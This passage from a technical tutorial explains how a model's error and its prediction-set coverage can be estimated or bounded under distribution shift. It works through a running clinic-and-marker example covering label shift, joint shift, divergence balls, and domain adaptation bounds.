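The last step requires an invertible confusion matrix. With two outcomes, the model must label sick and healthy patients as sick at different rates. The model can be inaccurate or biased, because the equations account for its mistakes. But a model that labels everyone healthy makes the same predictions whatever the disease rate is. In such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its final answers, or merging classes that the model can't separate. The method also needs source examples of every outcome that occurs in the target, because a disease that is absent from the source has no examples to reweight.

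A matrix that is barely invertible makes the estimate unstable. At the clinic, an error of one percentage point in the measured marker rate moves the estimated disease rate by about 1.3 points. If 30% of the sick and 25% of the healthy had the marker, the same error would move it by 20 points. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that likewise grows as the smallest singular value of the matrix shrinks. The bound also grows with the size of the ratios w, and they therefore advise people who can choose which cases to label to collect equal numbers from each class.

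Assuming label shift may determine nothing useful when the outcome can take many more values than the input. In one of Tasche's examples, the outcome is a real number and the input takes only two values, one of which rises in frequency from 16% in the source to 40% in the target. He ran an iterative estimation method from three starting points. All three runs reproduced the 40% almost perfectly but gave clearly different outcome distributions. Likewise, if the clinic distinguished three diagnoses, the marker rate would give one equation for two unknown frequencies.

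Errors in the estimated weights carry over to other quantities computed from them. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses the weights to estimate how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the true frequencies in the target. The estimates were reliable on several image collections, but they improved with the true weights in place of the estimated ones.

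The assumption fails if the newly sick differ from earlier sick patients. Suppose an outbreak brings milder cases, so that 70% of sick patients at the new clinic have the marker, while the rate among healthy patients stays at 2.6%. If half of all patients there have the marker, then 70% are sick and the model's error is 21.9%. Lipton and colleagues add that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the outcome, though they still expect label shift to be a good approximation in some of these cases.

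### One set of data, two answers

Both assumptions fit the old clinic's table and the new clinic's marker rate exactly, and each assumption gives a complete joint distribution for the new clinic.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, disease | 0.450 | 0.490 |
| Marker, no disease | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| No marker, disease | 0.025 | 0.109 |
| No marker, no disease | 0.475 | 0.391 |
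| Disease rate | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| Model's error | 7.5% | 11.9% |

Garg and colleagues illustrate their corollary with a bell-curve example that has the same structure. In the source, each class's inputs follow one of two bell curves, and a share α of cases belongs to the first class. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves, with a share β from the first curve.

With the sign error in their derivation corrected, the gap between the two answers has a simple form. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the two curves. The error under covariate shift minus the error under label shift is

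(α − β) [∫ φ₁φ₂/p over inputs where f predicts class 2 − ∫ φ₁φ₂/p over inputs where f predicts class 1].

The product φ₁φ₂ is large only where both classes are common, so the integrals measure how much of the ambiguous region falls on each side of the classifier's boundary. The answers agree if the classifier divides that region evenly or if the classes don't overlap. At the clinic, most of the ambiguity is among patients without the marker, whom the model classifies as healthy. Label shift raises the disease rate among these patients from 5% to 22%, which is why the error is higher.

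Prediction sets have the same problem. The weighted sets for the new clinic have 97.5% coverage under covariate shift. If the clinics differ by label shift instead, those sets omit the true outcome for every sick patient without the marker, and coverage is 89.1%, below the target of 93%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a corrected version that weights the scores by the ratio of outcome frequencies. At the new clinic, this raises the cut-off to 0.95, and every patient's prediction set contains both outcomes.

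To choose between the assumptions, the analyst has to find out why the marker became more common. Covariate shift is the better assumption if other doctors began referring patients who had tested positive, and label shift is better if the disease spread. If the analyst is sure that exactly one of these happened but can't tell which, they can claim the larger figure, 11.9%, as a bound.

### When referrals and an outbreak coincide

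The bound of 11.9% can fail if the disease spread and referrals also changed. Tasche studies factorizable joint shift, which covers this case. It requires the ratio of the joint distributions to be a product of one function of the input and one function of the outcome:

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = h(x) g(y).

Covariate shift is the special case where g is constant, and label shift is the case where h is constant. Tasche, building on work by Dong and colleagues, shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

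The restriction has a simple meaning when there are two outcomes. At the old clinic the odds of disease are 9 to 1 with the marker and 1 to 19 without it. A factorizable shift multiplies both odds by the same number t, the ratio of g for the sick to g for the healthy. The model's error at the new clinic is then

0.5/(1 + 9t) + 0.5 t/(19 + t).

Covariate shift corresponds to t = 1 and label shift to t = 5.3. But the marker results don't limit t, and the error ranges from 7.1% to 50% as t varies. The assumption excludes the reversed world, in which patients with the marker are less likely to be sick than the others, so it guarantees an error of at most 50%, the same as for a fair coin.

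Knowing the new clinic's disease rate as well is enough to determine the error. If the rate in a public registry were 50%, t would have to be 1.45 and the error would be 7.1%. Without the restriction, the error could be anything from 0% to 100% for the same marker and disease rates. Tasche proved in earlier work that, for two outcomes, exactly one solution always exists when the input and outcome frequencies are both known. For more general outcomes, he proposes an iterative calculation but has not proved that it converges.

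An analyst without a registry can get a single answer by adding an assumption. Tasche considers requiring g(y) to equal q(y)/p(y), the ratio of outcome frequencies. At the clinic, label shift is the only factorizable shift that satisfies this requirement and matches the marker rate, so the answer is again 11.9%. The added assumption selects this value of t, but the marker results provide no evidence for that assumption.

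### When a few features shift along with the outcome

Under a factorizable shift, the odds of an outcome change by the same factor for every input. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) describe a case where this is false. A company predicts which customers will leave, and two years later more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others. Among customers in the same state who made the same decision to leave or stay, the other features have the same distribution as before.

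Sparse joint shift allows the outcome and at most m of the d features to change together in any way, but assumes that the distribution of the remaining features, given the outcome and the features that changed, stays the same. The density ratio then depends only on the outcome and the features that changed. Sparse joint shift is label shift when m = 0 and unrestricted joint shift when m = d.

If the analyst knows which feature has shifted, the method amounts to solving for label shift separately at each value of that feature. Suppose the clinics also record age. At the old clinic, 90% of younger sick patients and 70% of older ones have the marker, and the rate among the healthy is 2.6% at any age. At the new clinic, half of the patients are older, and the marker appears in 40% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones. The label shift equation gives a disease rate of 43% for younger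 patients and 85% for older ones, and the model's error is 5.7% for the younger group and 25.9% for the older. The overall error is 15.8%. An analyst who ignored age would see the same marker rate of 50% and again calculate an error of 11.9%.

An analyst who doesn't know which feature has shifted needs a further condition. Chen and colleagues prove that the target inputs determine the whole joint distribution if the features outside both the true set and any rival set of at most m features distinguish the outcomes well enough. Formally, when the analyst fixes the values of the features in the two sets, the source probabilities of the remaining features, taken as one function for each outcome, must be linearly independent. This condition is the counterpart of an invertible confusion matrix. It can't hold if m is at least half of d, because the true set and a rival may then together include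 every feature. It therefore fails for the clinic with only age and marker. The clinic's data may fit both a change in age and disease and a change in marker and disease, and the model's error would differ between the two. A third feature that stayed stable, such as a second blood test, could rule out one of them.

To estimate a model's performance, Chen and colleagues search for a weight function that depends on few features and makes the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. They report that this reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard methods on real datasets with natural shifts. Guaranteeing the model's performance would also require evidence that only a few features had shifted, and a bound on the error from estimating the weights.

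## Limiting how far the joint distribution may move

An analyst who can't defend holding any part of the joint distribution fixed can let every cell of the clinic's table change but limit the total change. Many target distributions with different error rates remain possible, so the result is a bound on the worst error rate rather than an estimate of the actual one.

### A limit on total variation distance

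The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In a table, it equals the sum of the increases over all cells that grew. A mistake by the model is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than this distance. If the distance is at most r, then

R_Q(f) = Q(f(X) ≠ Y) ≤ P(f(X) ≠ Y) + r = R_P(f) + r.

The same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

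R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ (q − p) loss ≤ Σ over pairs with q > p of (q − p) ≤ r.

The first inequality drops the pairs that became less likely and replaces the loss on the remaining pairs with 1. Neither step can lower the sum.

Having the marker is also an event, and its probability is 20% at the old clinic and 50% at the new one, so r must be at least 0.3. At r = 0.3, the bound is 6% + 30% = 36%. A faulty test kit could produce exactly this error. If the kit wrongly reported the marker in 30 of every 100 patients, all of them healthy, the share of patients who are healthy but test positive would rise from 2% to 32%. The marker rate would then be 50%, the distance from the source 0.3, and the model's error 36%. No smaller bound is therefore valid at this radius, even if the new marker rate is known.

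The reversed world lies at a distance of 0.94. Any r below 0.94 excludes it, and at r = 0.94 the bound reaches 100%.

### A limit on the density ratio

Suppose instead that no pair of input and outcome is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source, so q(x, y) ≤ B p(x, y) everywhere. Then

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x, y) loss ≤ B Σ p(x, y) loss = B R_P(f).

Patients with the marker are 2.5 times as common at the new clinic. At least one of the two cells that make up this group must have grown by that factor or more, so B is at least 2.5. With B = 2.5, the bound is 2.5 × 6% = 15%, and again one target reaches it.

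| | Source | Worst target, r = 0.3 | Worst target, B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, disease | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Marker, no disease | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| No marker, disease | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| No marker, no disease | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model's error | 6% | 36% | 15% |

The ratio limit gives a lower figure because the model's mistakes are rare at the old clinic, and rare cells can't grow much under it. With the faulty test kit, healthy patients with a positive result become 16 times as common. The ratio limit also excludes any result that never occurred at the old clinic. If the test began giving an unreadable result for one patient in a thousand, no finite B would be valid, but a limit on total variation distance would need to allow only 0.001 for the change.

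Setting B to its smallest possible value forces both cells of patients with the marker to grow by a factor of exactly 2.5, so the disease rate among these patients stays at 90%. Only the disease rate among the other patients can change, from 5% to anything between 0% and 20%.

Both bounds depend on the source error, which is estimated from a sample and so carries sampling error. With 60 mistakes in 1,000 held-out patients, the upper limit on source error calculated earlier was 9.9%. Using that limit, the bound on error in the new environment is about 40% for r = 0.3 and 25% for B = 2.5. Most of the domain adaptation bounds that Redko and colleagues survey also add a distance to the source error, and three groups of results multiply the source error by a factor.

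### Divergence balls and the dual form

Distributionally robust optimisation seeks the decision with the lowest worst-case risk over a stated set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering it in 1958, in a study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early sets contained every distribution with given moments, but very different distributions can share the same moments. Researchers later turned to balls, which contain every distribution within a stated distance, the radius, of a reference distribution. Someone who already has a model only needs to find its worst-case risk over the ball, without searching for the model that minimises that risk.

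Many of these balls use an f-divergence. Since f is the model here, write φ for the function that defines the divergence. With w = q/p for the joint density ratio,

D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(w)], where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0.

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists two prominent choices: φ(t) = t log t, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)², which gives the χ²-divergence. Choosing φ(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation distance when the target contains no new pairs. A φ that is 0 up to B and infinite above B gives the ratio limit.

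The worst case seems to require a search over every distribution in the ball, but a dual form avoids it. Take any target within radius ρ, any λ > 0 and any number η. Then

R_Q(f) = E_P[w · loss]

= η + E_P[w(loss − η)]

≤ η + λρ + E_P[w(loss − η) − λφ(w)]

≤ η + λρ + λ E_P[φ*((loss − η)/λ)].

The second line holds because w averages 1 over the source, and the third because φ(w) averages at most ρ. The last line replaces w in each case with the value that makes the bracket largest, where φ*(s) is the maximum of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. This line doesn't involve Q, so source data are enough to calculate it. Every choice of λ and η gives a valid bound, and under mild conditions the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk.

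For the χ²-divergence, φ*(s) is at most s + s²/4. Setting η to the source risk and choosing the best λ gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + √(ρ Var_P(loss)).

The variance of the loss at the old clinic is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The change in the marker rate alone requires a radius of at least 0.2 × 1.5² + 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.5625, and the bound at that radius is 23.8%.

The target with 23.8% error has the marker in only 22.5% of patients, so the new clinic's marker results rule it out. If the analyst also requires a marker rate of 50%, only one target remains in the ball. It keeps the old disease rate for each marker result, and its error is 7.5%. Any change in those disease rates would push the divergence above 0.5625. An analyst who uses the marker rate and sets the χ² radius to the smallest value the inputs allow has therefore assumed covariate shift without stating it.

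If the loss is the error rate, minimising the worst-case error over these balls doesn't lead to a different classifier than minimising the source error. The worst-case error depends on the model only through its source error and rises with it until it reaches 100%.

### Wasserstein balls and the Lipschitz condition

A divergence ball does not depend on how similar two cases are. If φ(t)/t grows without limit, as it does for the Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences, the ball also excludes every target distribution with a pair that never occurs in the source. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that such balls exclude too many relevant distributions.

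A Wasserstein ball allows new cases if they are close to old ones. The analyst chooses a distance between any two input-outcome pairs, including the distance between a healthy outcome and a sick one. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between matched cases, over all ways of matching the source population P to the target population Q. If any two different pairs are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

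This radius bounds the risk only if a small move can't change the loss by much. The Lipschitz condition requires the loss to change by at most L per unit of distance. Matched cases then differ in loss by at most L times the distance between them, and averaging over the matching gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Lρ.

The dual form of the worst-case risk, with z for a source case and z′ for a place it could move to, is

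min over λ ≥ 0 of {λρ + E_P[max over z′ of (loss(z′) − λ · distance(z, z′))]}.

Each source case may move to a point with higher loss, with a penalty of λ per unit of distance moved. At λ = L, no move increases the loss by more than its penalty, so the expression reduces to R_P(f) + Lρ.

Error rates often violate the condition. Suppose the clinic measured the marker as a concentration and the model predicted disease above 10 units. Patients just below and just above 10 units would get opposite predictions however close their concentrations were, so no finite L would work. One remedy is to bound a smoother loss, such as the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Another is to show that every correctly classified case is at least a distance m from the nearest mistake. Then at most a share ρ/m of the population can go from correctly classified to misclassified, so the error is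 at most R_P(f) + ρ/m.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, try to make the Lipschitz bound checkable for neural networks. They assume covariate shift, limit the Wasserstein distance between the inputs to ρ, and calculate a bound L_f on how fast the network's output can change. With L_ℓ for the sensitivity of the loss to the output, their certificate is

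R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρ L_ℓ L_f.

This certificate can fail even when all its assumptions hold. A model that calls everyone healthy never changes its output, so L_f = 0, and the certificate limits the model's error at the new clinic to its source error of 22%. Under covariate shift, 47.5% of the new clinic's patients are sick and the model misses all of them, so its actual error is 47.5%. The proof holds the outcome distribution fixed when it compares the loss at two inputs, but the disease rate differs between those inputs. The rate rises from 5% to 90% when the marker goes from 0 to 1, so the missing term is 0.3 × 0.85, or 25.5 points, which is the entire gap between 22% and 47.5%.

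Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, include a term of this kind. They match source inputs to target inputs at nearly the lowest cost, with a small penalty that makes the matching unique. The covariate term S_cov is the cost of the matching. The concept term S_cpt is the average Wasserstein distance between the outcome distributions at matched inputs. The bound is

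R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L_f L′ S_cov + L S_cpt,

where L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the outcome. Earlier definitions of concept shift compare the two outcome distributions at the same input, which is impossible if that input occurs in only one environment. Matching avoids this problem.

But the concept term can be positive even when no outcome probability has changed. Without the penalty, the matching at the clinic pairs 30% of patients across marker groups. Under covariate shift, the disease rates in those pairs are 5% and 90%, so S_cpt is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. The bound is then 6% + 30% + 25.5% = 61.5% for a model whose error is 7.5%.

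The bound was much tighter in one of Chen and Xia's experiments. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families to predict enzyme stability and tested it on 120 others. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors, and the concept term explained most of the failure to generalise. On photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object, the bounds were looser but followed the same trend as the errors. Estimating the concept term requires labelled target cases, so the method is more suitable for analysing past shifts than for assessing a model at a new clinic that has no diagnoses.

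### Treating inputs and outcomes separately

The new clinic's marker rate is known, so the radius does not need to allow for changes in it. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) build prediction sets by reweighting the source cases to match the target inputs and placing an f-divergence ball only around the outcome distribution for each input.

Suppose the disease rates for each marker result may differ from the old ones by 10 percentage points on average over the new clinic's patients. Reweighting gives an error rate of 7.5%, and allowing for the change in disease rates raises the bound to 17.5%. A single total variation ball would need a radius of up to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to cover the same targets, which gives a bound of 46%.

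Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, study how the two parts of a joint distance combine. They list a finite number of environments, each with its own input distribution, and a finite number of labellers, each with its own outcome probabilities for each input. At the clinic, a labeller could be a group of doctors. For two combinations that differ in both respects, the total variation distance is at most

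distance between the inputs + average disagreement between the labellers.

The bound follows from changing the inputs first and the labeller second, then adding the two distances. The analyst can average the distance between labellers over either clinic's patients and use the smaller average. For the outbreak under label shift, the bound is 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, and the actual distance is 0.38.

The average disagreement depends on which patients the doctors see. If two groups of doctors disagree about one in five patients with the marker and agree about everyone else, they disagree about 4% of patients at the old clinic and 10% at the new one. Venkatesh and colleagues call this dependence a gating effect. In a simulation, they moved a bell-shaped input distribution in equal steps of about 0.38 in total variation distance. The joint distance rose sharply when the inputs entered the region where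 two labellers disagreed.

If the inputs stay fixed and each labeller always gives the same answer for the same input, the largest distance between any two labellers equals the highest rate at which any two disagree. The analyst can therefore measure the radius without knowing which labeller is right. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate that about 375 cases are enough to estimate the radius for ten labellers to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the labellers answer partly at random, the disagreement rate can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. For example, if two doctors each independently label 90% of patients with the marker as sick, they will disagree about 18% of those patients, even though their outcome probabilities are identical.

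They also prove that no learning method can entirely avoid this error. If two groups of doctors disagree about 10% of patients, any classifier is wrong about at least 5% of patients according to at least one of the groups.

The measured radius covers only combinations of the listed environments and labellers, and mixtures of those combinations. If doctors at a new clinic use a diagnostic rule that no doctor at the old clinic uses, the disagreement among the old clinic's doctors does not limit the error at the new one.

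### Prediction sets that hold over a ball

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) extend conformal prediction to every target distribution in an f-divergence ball around the source. In their introductory experiment, they reweighted the test data from nine regression datasets along the main direction of variation in the inputs. Ordinary 95% prediction intervals often fell short of 95% coverage, even when the shift was small.

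Their method relies on two facts. Turning each case into a score can't increase the divergence, so a limit on the joint distribution also limits the distribution of scores. And a cut-off divides the scores into covered and missed cases, so finding the worst target for that cut-off is a problem about two probabilities. If the source coverage is β, the lowest possible target coverage g(β) is the smallest z that satisfies

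β φ(z/β) + (1 − β) φ((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The analyst finds the source coverage β for which g(β) = 1 − α and uses the cut-off that gives this coverage on held-out source cases. The robust set is therefore an ordinary conformal set with a higher coverage target, β.

Under the ratio limit, the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of B. At the old clinic, a cut-off of 0.90 misses 4% of patients, so with B = 2.5, coverage at the new clinic is at least 90%. Guaranteeing 93% coverage there would require a miss rate of at most 2.8% at the old clinic. The cut-off would then rise to 0.95, and every patient's set would contain both outcomes.

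For the χ²-divergence with φ(t) = (t − 1)², the solution is g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)), or zero if this is negative. The preprint has 2ρ in place of ρ, which is correct for φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2. With the radius of 0.5625 that the marker rate requires, the cut-off of 0.90 guarantees only 81% coverage.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that if the true divergence is no larger than ρ, coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1), and a small correction to the cut-off removes this shortfall. If the true divergence is larger than ρ, the guaranteed coverage declines gradually as the excess grows.

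### Choosing the radius

All these bounds depend on a radius for the joint distribution, and unlabelled inputs give only a lower limit on it. The new clinic's marker rate is compatible with any total variation distance from 0.3 to 0.94 and any largest density ratio from 2.5 to 25. If the marker rate had stayed at 20%, the lower limits would be 0 for the distance and 1 for the ratio, and an analyst who used either as the radius would report a bound of 6% with no protection against changed outcomes.

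The figures of 36% and 15% therefore apply only at the smallest radius that the inputs allow. Even the outbreak under label shift lies outside both limits. In the milder outbreak described earlier, where only 70% of the sick have the marker, the error is 21.9%, above the 15% bound, although the marker rate is the same.

The radius of a ball around the observed data must not shrink as the data accumulate, because a new clinic may differ from the old one however many records the old one has. Standard practice in robust optimisation, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, is to shrink the radius to zero as the data accumulate. This makes sense if the true distribution is the one that produced the data and the only doubt comes from the limited sample.

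One reply to the objection is to set the radius from past shifts. Labelled data from two earlier environments give at least a lower limit on the distance between them, because total variation distance can't be smaller than the change in a model's error. Cauchois and colleagues cite Recht and others, who built new test sets for two well-known image collections by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by more than 11 on the other, so the total variation distance between the joint distributions for the second was at least 0.11, even though the original was carefully replicated.

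Past shifts can justify a radius for the next shift only if the next shift is comparable to them. Suppose 19 clinics have opened under similar conditions, and the order in which clinics open is unrelated to how far they differ from the old clinic. Then the chance that the twentieth differs from the old clinic by more than all the others did is at most 1 in 20. The analyst could apply the same argument directly to the model's error at the 19 clinics, without measuring distance. A radius is useful when the model is new, because it doesn't depend on which model the clinics used.

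Cauchois and colleagues suggest a way to choose ρ from a single dataset. They search the validation data for groups of similar inputs with poor coverage and set ρ so that the prediction sets cover most such groups adequately. They call the method well motivated but heuristic. Selecting a group by its inputs creates only covariate shift, so the old clinic's groups contain no evidence about how doctors elsewhere diagnose the disease.

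The other reply is to start from the claim and report the largest radius at which it still holds. Cauchois and colleagues define this quantity for prediction sets as the largest divergence that a given cut-off can cover. For error rates, we only need to solve each bound for its radius. Suppose the new clinic will accept the model if its error is at most 20%.

| Measure | Smallest value the marker rate allows | Error bound at that value | Value in the outbreak under label shift | Largest value that keeps the bound at 20% |
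|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Largest density ratio | 2.5 | 15% | 2.72 | 3.33 |
| χ²-divergence | 0.56 | 23.8% | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The total variation and χ² bounds can't support the claim, because the marker rate alone requires a larger radius than the 20% limit allows. The ratio bound can support it if no combination of marker and disease is more than 3.33 times as common as at the old clinic. This means that at most 6.7% of the new clinic's patients may be healthy but have the marker, and at most 13.3% may be sick but lack it. Doctors at the new clinic can judge whether these limits are plausible, but they would find it hard to judge a χ²-divergence of 0.35. In the milder outbreak, 21% of patients are sick but lack the marker, so the condition fails.

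## Comparing inputs and assuming one model fits both environments

A radius for the joint distribution has to cover changes in outcomes that the analyst can't see. Another approach is to measure the change in inputs from unlabelled data, and to limit the change in outcomes by assuming that one model predicts well in both environments. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a bound of this kind in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), and many later methods are based on it.

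### The divergence, lambda and the bound

Let H be a class of models that contains f, such as all linear classifiers. Any two models h and h′ in the class disagree on some set of inputs, and that set may be more common in one environment than in the other. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest such difference:

d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − Q(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|.

Half the divergence can't exceed the total variation distance between the inputs, because total variation distance takes the maximum over every event. Restricting the divergence to disagreements also makes it easier to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues point out that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of total variation distance for arbitrary distributions, but a finite sample can give one of the divergence if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can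 label in every possible way.

The assumption about outcomes concerns the shared-model error, lambda:

λ = min over h in H of [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)].

Write h* for the model that reaches this minimum. The bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d/2 + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreement. If f is wrong about a case, either h* is wrong about it too or f and h* disagree.

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(f(X) ≠ h*(X))

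≤ R_Q(h*) + P(f(X) ≠ h*(X)) + d/2

≤ R_Q(h*) + R_P(f) + R_P(h*) + d/2.

The second line replaces the disagreement between f and h* on the target with their disagreement on the source, which adds at most d/2. The third line holds because f and h* can disagree about a source case only if at least one of them is wrong about it. The errors of h* on the source and the target add up to λ.

At the clinic, let H contain all four functions of the marker: call everyone healthy, call everyone sick, follow the marker, or reverse it. Any two of these models disagree on no patients, all patients, only those with the marker, or only those without it. The share of patients with the marker rises from 20% to 50%, so half the divergence is 0.3.

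If the disease rate for each marker result is the same at both clinics, the best shared model predicts disease when the marker is present. Its error is 6% at the old clinic and 7.5% at the new one, which gives a sum, λ, of 0.135. In the reversed case, where the sick patients at the new clinic are exactly those without the marker, the best shared model predicts that everyone is healthy. Its error is 22% at the old clinic and 50% at the new one, so λ is 0.72.

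| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Reversed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Half the divergence | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lambda | 13.5% | 17.9% | 72% |
| Bound | 49.5% | 53.9% | 108% |
| Model's actual error | 7.5% | 11.9% | 100% |

The first two rows are the same in every column because they depend only on the old clinic's records and the new clinic's marker results. Only lambda differs between the worlds, and it depends on diagnoses that the new clinic doesn't have.

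### What unlabelled data can estimate

As with the density ratio, the analyst can estimate the divergence by finding the classifier that best separates equal numbers of source and target inputs. Each candidate classifier guesses one environment for inputs on which two models in H disagree, and the other environment for the rest. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction e_P of source inputs and e_Q of target inputs, half the divergence is 1 − e_P − e_Q. At the clinic, the best classifier guesses "new clinic" for every patient with the marker. It misclassifies 20% of the old clinic's patients and 50% of the new clinic's, so half the divergence is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, as before.

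The finite-sample version of the bound adds a margin for sampling error. With V for the VC dimension and m unlabelled inputs from each environment, the margin is

4 √((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

V is 2 in the clinic example, so 1,000 patients from each clinic give a margin of 74 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The margin is this wide because the formula works for any class. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the two marker rates gives about 9 points.

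For linear classifiers, finding the best separator is computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier instead. This classifier may miss a better way to separate the environments, so it gives only a lower limit on the divergence, while a guarantee needs an upper limit.

Ben-David and colleagues tested this approximation by classifying Amazon reviews of five types of product as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. Sources further from clothing by this measure led to higher target error. But for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above 50%, so the measure helped rank sources but gave no useful guarantee. They treated lambda as negligible here because a classifier that gives positive weight to positive words should work for any product. This argument about language is reasonable, but unlabelled reviews couldn't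 have confirmed it.

Measuring lambda takes labelled target cases, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of them to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. The problem is common, and in the survey by Redko and colleagues, 16 of the 24 groups of bounds contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data.

One variant, by Mansour and colleagues, replaces the source error of f with the rate at which f disagrees with the best source model. It also replaces lambda with the target error of the best target model plus the rate at which the best source and target models disagree in the source. At the clinic, this gives 37.5% under covariate shift, better than 49.5%, and 130% in the reversed world, worse than 108%.

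### Lambda as a restriction

The analyst can't measure λ, but doctors might be able to argue that it is at most some value λ₀, for example because the marker is a direct product of the disease. The permitted targets are then all distributions with the observed marker rate and λ ≤ λ₀.

The general bound is loose over this set, because the divergence term allows for disagreement between any two models in the class. But the shared model h* must itself have a source error of at most λ₀, which may rule out most of the class. Its target error is at most λ₀ − R_P(h*), so

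R_Q(f) ≤ max over h in H with R_P(h) ≤ λ₀ of [Q(f(X) ≠ h(X)) + λ₀ − R_P(h)].

Once λ₀ is given, every term on the right can be computed from source labels and target inputs. With λ₀ = 13.5%, only the model that follows the marker has a low enough source error, and the bound is 13.5% − 6% = 7.5%. With λ₀ = 20%, the bound is 14%. When λ₀ reaches 22%, the model that predicts everyone is healthy also has a low enough source error. Its predictions differ from f's for half of the new clinic's patients, so the bound jumps from 16% to 50%. The jump corresponds to the real possibility that nobody at the new clinic is sick.

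A larger class makes a small λ more plausible, since more models could fit both environments. It also includes more models that agree on the source and disagree on the target. In a class as large as the set of functions a big neural network can represent, many models have almost no source error but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, so even assuming λ₀ = 0 may rule out very little.

### Two impossibility theorems

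Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm cannot remove the need for either of the two terms, even if covariate shift also holds. Their result covers every learner that takes any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier.

- **Covariate shift and small lambda are not enough.** The theorem requires that, on some part of the input space, the sets of inputs that the models label 1 are nested and number more than two. Cut-offs on a scale satisfy this. For every ε > 0 there are then a source and a distribution of target inputs with the following property: for every learner and all sample sizes, some rule for the outcomes satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε, yet the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.
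- **Covariate shift and small divergence are not enough.** The condition here is that the VC dimension of the class is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The conclusion is the same, with d ≤ ε in place of λ ≤ ε.

The construction for small divergence alternates 1,000 source points with 1,000 target points along a scale. The class contains every model that predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. All source outcomes are 0. The target outcomes are all 0 in one world and all 1 in another.

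1. Two cut-offs disagree about the points between them. Because source and target points alternate, any such interval contains almost equal numbers of each, and half the divergence is only 0.001.
2. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no input occurs in both environments and so no input has outcome probabilities that changed.
3. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. As with the flipped outcomes in the unrestricted case, its errors in the two worlds add up to 1.
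4. For any samples the learner might receive, its error is therefore at least 1/2 in at least one of the worlds. It follows that in one of them this happens with probability at least 1/2.

Lambda is 0 if the target outcomes are all 0 and close to 1 if they are all 1. As in the clinic example, lambda is the only term that differs between the two cases.

The construction for small lambda puts the target inputs where few source cases fall. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the source outcome is 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. All target inputs lie above 0.99. Predicting 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it gives a source error of 1%, and no target error if the target outcomes are all 0. Predicting 1 everywhere gives a source error of 2%, and no target error if the target outcomes are all 1. Lambda is therefore at most 2% in either case. To preserve covariate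 shift in both cases, the proof again alternates source and target points above 0.99.

Without that alternation, the same example shows that reweighting can increase target error. A learner that minimises ordinary source error chooses the cut-off at 0.97, which predicts 0 for every target case. A learner that reweights the source to match the target uses only the source cases above 0.99, all of which have outcome 1, and predicts 1. Reweighting therefore lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the target outcomes are all 1, and raises it from 0% to 100% if they are all 0. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, so it doesn't contradict the derivation of importance weighting, but the learner has the same data in both cases.

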